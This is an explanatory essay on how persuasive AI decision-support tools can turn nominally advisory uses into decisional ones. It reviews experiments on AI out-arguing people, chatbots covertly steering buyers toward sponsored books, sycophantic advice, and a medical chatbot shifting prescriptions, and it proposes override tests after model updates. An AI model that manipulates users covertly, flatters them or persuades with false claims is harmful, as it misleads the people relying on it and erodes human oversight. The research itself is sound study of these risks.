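1. A use of AI is advisory only if people reject the output when there is good reason to.
2. People reject a more persuasive tool less often, whatever the quality of its advice.
3. A tool can become more persuasive while the organisation's rules and job descriptions stay the same.

If all three are true, an advisory use can turn decisional with no change of label.

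The premise about good reasons restates the definition of "advisory", so no experiment can refute it, although anyone who thinks the signature determines whether a use is advisory will dispute that definition. A supplier can also clearly change a tool's output without the customer changing its rules. The disputed premise is the one about persuasion, mainly because of the words "whatever the quality". If better arguments led a loan officer to accept more of the tool's sound recommendations but no more of its bad ones, the tool would have more influence and her use of it would still be advisory.

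People seem to rely on the difference between advice and decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants chose an AI adviser, or none, for several tasks. They chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser and 38% when it would act for them. Being more cautious about letting an AI act makes sense if people still make their own decisions after getting advice, but it protects them much less if the advice determines what they do.

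### AI against champions and canvassers

The strongest evidence that AI systems can out-argue people comes from four experiments with 6,923 participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired each participant with an AI system or a human persuader for a text conversation, without saying which. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

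The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. One group was made up of the top performers from a tournament of 1,154 contestants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically each held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

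| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

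The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and predicted it better when the researchers counted false claims along with true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

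That finding is directly relevant to the phrase "whatever the quality". A loan officer who spent one minute checking each of 37 claims would need 37 minutes, but the typical conversation lasted 14.

A loan officer also knows more about lending than most people know about policy, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. The effects faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about elections but less so about individual decisions, because a bank may send a refusal letter the same afternoon, before the effect fades.

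In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI raised it by 21.3%.

### Whether people still reject wrong advice

Quiz questions have correct answers, so a quiz can show whether people resist bad advice more than good, which policy opinions can't. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers and gave most of them a chat partner. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person who earned money by persuading. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer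 or the wrong one.

| Partner | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Participants followed Claude's advice more often than the human partners' advice, by 3.5 percentage points when the advice was right and 10.3 when it was wrong. The gap may have been smaller for correct advice partly because participants already followed 85% of the correct human advice, which left little room for improvement.

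Yet participants rejected more than half of Claude's wrong answers, and they learned to follow its wrong arguments less often. Over the ten questions, that rate fell by about 1.6 points per question, with no clear fall for its right arguments. This is good evidence against the idea that people accept persuasive advice regardless of quality. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so participants had far more chances to become wary than users of a tool that errs once in 50 cases would.

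Office software usually shows a prediction with text beside it, and that text can make people less selective about which predictions they follow. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw explanations in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations led people to follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and did not improve people's accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones, but that result needs to be replicated.

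Resistance to persuasion also depends on the person. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a role-playing exercise about how language models learn cut people's odds of being persuaded by an AI by 42%. The odds fell in every scenario, including a charity appeal that the researchers classed as ethical, so the exercise may have made people harder to persuade in general without making them better judges of advice.

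Persuasive tools make people reject less advice, both good and bad. People still reject some of the bad advice, though, and they reject more of it when mistakes are frequent and easy to see. In lending, wrongful refusals stay hidden, so people may be less likely to reject the advice that leads to them.

### Choosing a book

A shop can also use persuasion to promote products that are no better than the others. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. A computer randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the rest. Readers choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

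| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Every reader could ignore the chatbot, but most did not notice that it was steering them. Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference, while instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 points with the interface unchanged. The labels and the warning reduced the effect by at most 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that labeling an output "advice" will make people treat it as advice.

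Readers may have had no strong preference among the books, and choosing a novel matters less than choosing a mortgage. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, readers whom the chatbot had steered kept their choice about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share who kept their choice fell by only about 5 points. So the experiment shows that a chatbot can determine which of several acceptable options a person takes, but it gives much weaker evidence that a chatbot could talk someone into something they would regret.

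The same gap between influence and awareness appeared in investment advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three comparable pharmaceutical shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. Some heard arguments adapted to their circumstances and values, though the recommendation and evidence were the same for everyone. The adapted arguments raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%. People who heard them felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. A bank that surveyed its officers about their software would probably miss a change like this.

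An adviser of this kind may also be popular. When participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* chose whom to ask about a dilemma, they most often chose an adviser that argued from the participants' own values for the option those values seemed to oppose. This preference may reflect an admirable wish to hear the other side, but it also makes people receptive to a persuasive tool.

### More convincing advice, no more giving

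A November 2026 study found almost the opposite of the Save the Children experiment. Maier and colleagues asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could all be due to chance.

ChatGPT wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and included more facts and reasons. People found its advice more convincing but did not give more money. The sample was large enough to reveal a large increase, and the published figures imply that ChatGPT's advice raised average giving by at most about £1, or 1% of the prize, compared with no advice. In the Save the Children experiment, the AI raised average giving by 21% of the bonus.

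Claude's instructions were to raise money by explaining what donations achieve, while ChatGPT's described the lottery and said that a user would ask for advice, without naming a desired result. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the £35.90 that people suggested to each other. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it largely adapted to the person, so its advice was unlikely to change the average gift.

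The instruction is a plausible explanation because in the book experiment, where nothing else changed, it more than doubled the share of readers who chose sponsored books. But the donation studies also differ in other ways. Giving up a possible £97 is harder than giving up £1. Maier and colleagues told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human, although only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had one. Participants with an adviser also stated a preliminary amount before the conversation, which may have anchored them. The instruction probably accounts for much of the gap, but measuring how much would require testing the same chatbot with each set of instructions on the same donation.

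Finding an argument convincing is also different from acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. How much each version of the AI changed opinions was unrelated to how much it increased signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

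The lottery study is therefore a counterexample to the claim that more convincing advice must change decisions. It is less reassuring for a bank or hospital, because decision support usually does favour a particular result. The INSPIRE prompt, for example, is meant to reduce the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics.

### Advice that flatters

Much of what ChatGPT did in the lottery study was sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and support what they already think. Unlike steering, sycophancy doesn't impose a choice on a loan officer, but it may reinforce a first impression that good advice would have corrected.

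Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether sycophancy drives people to extremes. They used 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing and estimating probabilities. In each of ten tasks, participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or nobody, and then decided. If sycophancy does drive people to extremes, the chats should have pushed those who leaned in opposite directions further apart.

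The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers. It also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% had expected the gap between the sides to widen.

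The chatbot still supplied facts and some opposing arguments, and Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount the flattery they have learned to expect. Two results fit this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. And when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, it moderated people less, though it still did not leave them further apart than no chat did.

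These results reflect well on users, who got something useful from slanted advice and changed their decisions mostly because of information the chatbot gave them. But they appear to correct for the amount of slant they are used to, so they can be misled when that amount changes.

### Patients who brought the advice with them

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a medical chatbot changed what doctors prescribed, although nobody had asked it to and it gave the doctors no output. The experiment ran for a month in the summer of 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, a computer randomly chose half of the appointments and sent those patients a link to the chatbot. The doctors did not know about the experiment. The analysis covers 11,666 visits, and patients used the chatbot before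 17% of the visits for which they had a link.

Most patients described symptoms and asked what was wrong, and the chatbot usually brought up treatment itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot discussed them in 59% of its replies. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicines. But when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

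The doctors' decisions moved the same way.

| Decision | Share of all visits | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming the link made no difference to patients who ignored it. The whole effect then came from the 17.1% of visits where someone used the link beforehand, so the effect for those visits is 4.6 / 0.171, or about 27. This estimate applies to patients who choose to use such a tool. At this hospital, they were more often young, male and employed.

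Each doctor decided what to prescribe, signed for it and could refuse whatever the patient asked. Judged by who signed, the chatbot had no part in the decision, but it had a considerable effect on it through the patient's questions and wishes. A doctor can't inspect the basis of a recommendation that reaches her this way, and consultations lasted about nine minutes.

The doctors filtered what patients told them, but partly according to their own attitudes. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow medical advice. Neither attitude shows that a doctor judged the individual request well. But the fall in traditional medicines was concentrated among doctors who had prescribed more of them than their colleagues, and antibiotics followed a similar pattern, so some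 of the missing prescriptions may well have been unnecessary.

The chatbot influenced how the doctors treated patients who used it, but it didn't change their general habits. They treated patients without a link the same way as a separate group of 62 doctors whose patients didn't have the chatbot, and the difference between the groups vanished when the experiment ended.

Chen and colleagues don't claim that care became better or worse. Total spending did not clearly change. Slightly fewer patients with a link returned within two weeks, but that result is uncertain and could mean several things. In a survey that only 13% of patients answered, 84.5% of those with a link intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. The chatbot may have led patients to treat what the doctor said as advice they could weigh, even as it influenced what the doctor ordered.

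None of this makes the use decisional. Most patients probably left with a prescription whether or not they had used the chatbot, and nobody tested whether doctors would refuse a harmful request. But the experiment shows that advice can favor one choice even when nobody has told the software to persuade. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' caution about liability. A developer may be sued if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

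The result also contrasts with the trial by Tao and colleagues, in which specialists received a chatbot's report directly and did not detectably change their tests or treatments. An effect of 16 or 27 points would probably have shown up there. The comparison is loose because the chatbots, hospitals and patients differed, but a doctor may find it easier to ignore a report than a patient in front of her who doesn't want antibiotics.

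### When persuasion improves decisions

A defender of persuasive tools can reply that people ought to change their minds when they hear good information. If a tool is usually right, making it more persuasive should improve decisions, and resisting it would be a mistake.

The quiz supports this. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised this by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. If it argued for the right answer in a share q of cases, the average change in accuracy would be:

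12.2q − 15.1(1 − q)

This is positive once q is above about 55%. At 95%, Claude would raise accuracy by about 11 points, and the less persuasive human partners would raise it by about 7. The calculation assumes that people would resist the rare wrong argument as often as they did in a quiz where half the arguments were wrong. They would probably resist it less, so the benefit might be smaller, but it seems unlikely to disappear. Persuasion could also help people who reject advice too readily, like the doctors who did little better with GPT-4 than without it.

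The reply is right about accuracy, but it doesn't settle who is deciding. The gain in the example comes from the tool being right 95% of the time, and the person adds little beyond agreeing. In the policy conversations, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't filter out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI. A bank may reasonably accept that, but it then has to check the tool as it would any system that makes its lending decisions, and it can no longer treat its officers as the safeguard.

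Information leaves the decision with a person if she can test it. The officer can check two facts about an applicant against the file, but not 37 claims that arrive faster than she can read. An organisation can make this easier by limiting how much the software writes. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages of about 50 words at human speed, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. The limit would also weaken good arguments, and a hospital might decide that the extra accuracy of fuller advice is worth more than the extra independence.

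### If an update changes the tool overnight

Many organisations use a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace it with one that may be noticeably more or less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The prompt also affected persuasiveness. An instruction to rely on information cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the other models in that experiment became, if anything, slightly more persuasive. A developer can also change a model's persuasiveness without making it bigger. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier work in which later rounds of training mattered far more than size.

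The direction of the advice can also change with the model. The researchers in the Chinese experiment put the patients' opening messages to six other models. All recommended tests freely, but when they mentioned ordinary medicines, they recommended them without a warning between 10% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. If the hospital had switched models halfway through the month, prescribing might have changed again, even with the same doctors and the same kinds of patients. Users who had learned to correct for the old model's slant would be making the wrong corrections for the new one.

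A bank's usual statistics might barely register such a change. Suppose its tool makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 50 of them wrong. These figures are invented:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 940 of 950 | 945 of 950 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 98% |

The agreement rate rises by two points, which a manager could take as a sign that the tool has improved. But officers now catch only 30% of its mistakes, down from 60%, so the use has moved much closer to being decisional. This change could happen overnight, and an applicant refused afterwards would have no way of knowing about it.

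The bank could find out by giving its officers old files that include some wrong recommendations, half written by the old model and half by the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, it would need about 42 wrong recommendations from each model, or more if only a few officers took part. It could also let a random half of its officers keep the old model for a month and compare overrides between the two groups, much as the university compared two scoring models in college admissions.

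Both tests require the bank to know that an update is coming, but the supplier may never tell it. The supplier usually can't see which of the model's mistakes the officers catch, because the bank is the one that sees their overrides. A contract that requires the supplier to give notice, and to keep the old version running during the test, would let the bank check the new model before using it on real applicants.
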